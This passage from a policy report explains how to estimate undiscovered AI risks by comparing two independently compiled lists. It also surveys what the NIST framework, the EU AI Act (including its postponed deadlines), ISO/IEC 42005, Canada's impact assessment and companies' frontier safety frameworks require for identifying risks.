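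Software engineers use the same reasoning when two people inspect a program separately. If one finds n1 faults, the other finds n2, and m faults are on both lists, then:

estimated total = n1 × n2 ÷ m

Suppose the council's caseworkers find 30 risks and a group of benefits advisers finds 20, with 12 in common.

estimated total = 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50

found so far = 30 + 20 − 12 = 38

estimated number missed = 50 − 38 = 12

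The calculation also gives each group's coverage, the share of the real risks that it found. The caseworkers found 12 of the 20 risks that the advisers found, so their estimated coverage is 60 per cent. The advisers found 12 of the caseworkers' 30, or 40 per cent.

With counts this small, chance has a large effect. A standard formula gives a 95 per cent range for the total number of risks from 38, the number already found, to about 61, so the groups may have missed anywhere from none to more than 20.

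The estimate also depends on how the team merges duplicates. It rises to 75 if a strict reader accepts only eight of the 12 matches, and falls to 40 if a generous reader finds 15. It is sensible to have two people match the lists separately and to calculate the estimate from each person's matches.

### When the estimate is wrong

The formula assumes that being on one list makes a risk no more or less likely to be on the other. This is rarely true, and two invented examples show how much that affects the estimate.

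| | Found by one method | Found by the other | Found by both | Estimated total | Real total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both methods find the same easy risks | 36 | 36 | 26 | 50 | 80 |
| The methods look for different kinds of risk | 27 | 27 | 5 | 146 | 60 |

In the top row, 40 risks are easy to find and 40 are hard. Each method finds 80 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones. Because their lists are very similar, the formula gives an estimate of only about four missing risks, when 34 are missing. This underestimate is a serious danger in practice, since most people who think about a chatbot's risks will list invented answers and privacy leaks.

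In the bottom row, 30 risks are technical and 30 are non-technical. Testers find 80 per cent of the technical risks and 10 per cent of the non-technical ones, while a consultation finds 10 per cent and 80 per cent. The two lists share so few risks that the formula gives an estimate of 97 missing risks, although only 11 are missing. If the lists shared none, m would be zero and the formula would give no estimate.

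The estimate leaves out risks that neither method could find. If both groups consider only conversations in English, the estimate cannot include what happens to a tenant who writes in Polish. It also excludes harms that take years to develop, unless at least one group could foresee them.

The estimate is therefore most useful when two groups apply a similar method to the same part of the system. Both groups will probably favour risks that are easy to find, which makes the estimate too low, so the council can treat it as a rough minimum. An estimate of 12 missed risks is a good reason to bring in another group, but an estimate of zero isn't a reason to stop looking. The groups must also finish their lists before they see each other's, because copying inflates the overlap. This is another reason to record who found each risk, and when.

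Nobody seems to have applied the technique to the risks of AI systems. Rismani and colleagues used two kinds of hazard analysis on the same text-to-image models, and Zhou and colleagues matched generated risks to a list from practitioners, but neither team used the overlap to estimate the total number of risks. Trying it would take researchers little work, since they already have the lists. Siddique assumed coverage figures for the analyst and the model when calculating how analysts work with language models, and an experiment with separate lists could estimate both figures.

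### What the rules ask for

Laws and standards on AI risk mostly specify what evidence an organisation should consider, and let the organisation decide when it has looked hard enough. None of the six sets of rules in the table requires the organisation to estimate what it missed.

| Rule | Evidence from the system | Evidence from people | Evidence from users' reports and incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
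| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Tests with documented methods and measures | Users, outside experts and affected communities, as the organisation judges necessary | Past uses in similar settings, public incident reports and outside feedback |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Analysis of foreseeable risks and misuse, and tests before release | No explicit duty to consult, but providers must consider children and other vulnerable groups | Data gathered after release |
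| EU AI Act, Article 27 | A description of how, how long and how often the organisation will use the system | The groups likely to be affected, with consultation encouraged only in the Act's preamble | A plan for handling complaints |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Evaluations of the model, including open-ended testing | Interviews, expert panels and community consultation, among other options | Incident databases, similar models and feedback after release |
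| ISO/IEC 42005 | Records of the system, its data and its setting | The people affected, and possible benefits and harms to them | Reviews of the assessment as the system changes |
| Canada's impact assessment | Questions about the design and data | Questions about consultation, and outside review for systems with a high impact | Little before release |

The NIST framework is voluntary. It covers identifying risks mainly under "Map" and testing for them under "Measure". It recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. It recommends consulting affected communities only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a council with a high tolerance for risk could follow the framework without consulting any tenants.

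NIST is revising the framework. According to a notice on its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, on 9 December. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", but the draft also covers ordinary AI systems. The US administration is trying to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026). The draft keeps the four main functions and 72 subcategories, adds material on agents and generative AI, and clarifies who does what. Comments are open until 8 February 2027, so version 1.0 remains the finished text for now. An organisation that uses either version as a checklist should also look for discrimination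 and environmental damage, whatever the final wording.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, is also voluntary. It gives guidance on assessing how an AI system and its foreseeable misuse could affect individuals and society. It therefore fits the tenant's concerns better than the general ISO vocabulary, which defines risk in terms of an organisation's objectives.

Canada requires federal projects to complete a questionnaire that assigns them an impact level from I to IV. As Irigoyen and colleagues describe it, level I projects have basic documentation duties, while level IV projects, which involve decisions such as parole, need outside peer review and a human who can override the system. The Treasury Board, which oversees the rules, can suspend a project that ignores them. Because the answers determine how much outside review a project gets, a team that overlooks a risk may also avoid the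 review that would have found it.

### The EU's duties and their new dates

Article 9 of the AI Act applies to the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them or sell them under their own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must also assess risks from foreseeable misuse and from problems that appear in data collected after release, and repeat the process throughout the system's life.

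The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. Entry 7 would probably qualify, but entry 19 would not, because no change to the software can stop a council from closing its advice line.

Article 27 partly fills that gap. It requires public bodies, and some private organisations, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. They must describe things that a council, for example, knows better than its supplier does: who is likely to be affected, what could harm those people, how staff will supervise the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong.

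These rules don't apply to an English council using a chatbot for its own residents. The Act lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits. An EU city's chatbot would probably fall into this category if it decided whether a tenant qualifies, but probably not if it only explained the eligibility rules. Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have counted too.

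Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them that July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles 9 and 27, for listed uses such as benefits and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 9, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
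| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

Systems already on the market before the new dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city could therefore buy a system for assessing benefit claims in 2027 and have no duty under Article 27 for several years.

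The amending law also lets an organisation copy relevant parts of its data protection assessment into the rights assessment. This saves work, but the data protection assessment covers what happens to tenants' personal details, and a tenant can lose money because of a wrong deadline even if nobody misuses her data. The EU's AI Office must also produce a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool. This may help small organisations, but Xia and colleagues criticised earlier questionnaires because the results depend on the assessors' own beliefs, and that criticism would apply here too.

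Two other changes should make testing easier. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to detect bias when artificial or anonymous data would not work. The amending law extends this permission to the organisations that use those systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems. It also spells out what the original provider must give a company that turns its AI system into a high-risk one, including testing access and information about known limitations and failure modes. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a buyer should check the contract for such a clause.

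Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended text. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for the makers of these models to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter, which is for the most capable models, agree to consider four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to search for other risks on a similar scale. According to the EU's amending law, signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Companies can, however, rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

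### What AI companies have promised about unknown risks

Many developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses 12 of them against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored each company from 0 per cent, for not mentioning a practice, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment.

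| Part of risk identification | Highest score | Other results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covering known risks | OpenAI, 63% | Google DeepMind, 43% |
| Looking for unknown risks | No company above 10% | Nine of the 12 companies, 0% |
| Modelling how a risk leads to harm | Meta, 41% | xAI, 31% |
| Risk identification overall | OpenAI, 32% | Median 16%; Cohere, Microsoft and Naver lowest, 7% |

Most companies monitored two to four kinds of danger, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and few explained why they had left others out. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming might reveal unknown risks, and NVIDIA mentioned that it may test for "emerging risks". None described a process for finding new categories of risk.

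A company that combined the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 47 per cent for risk identification, about three times the median. It would find almost nothing to copy on unknown risks in the current frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI's first framework, a trial version, included a dedicated workstream for adding new categories of risk as they emerged.

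A score of 0 per cent means only that the framework has no such commitment, and the company may still look for unknown risks. OpenAI's replays of past conversations, for example, include an automated search for misbehaviour that is not yet on its list. The assessment left out such work because it covered only the frameworks. Another weakness is that the criteria come from a proposal for AI risk management that SaferAI staff had helped to write, and the organisation contributed to G42's framework, which came third overall. The scores also predate some revisions, including the version that Anthropic released in February 2026. These weaknesses cast little doubt on the result for unknown risks, because the researchers published their reasons for each score and anyone can check whether a framework describes a process for finding them.

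The difference between what a company does and what it promises still matters to outsiders. A company can drop a search it never promised to do, and a hospital or council that buys the model would have no way of knowing. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Companies that sign the EU's code, however, have to submit frameworks that meet set criteria, including a process for identifying risks beyond the four the code names.
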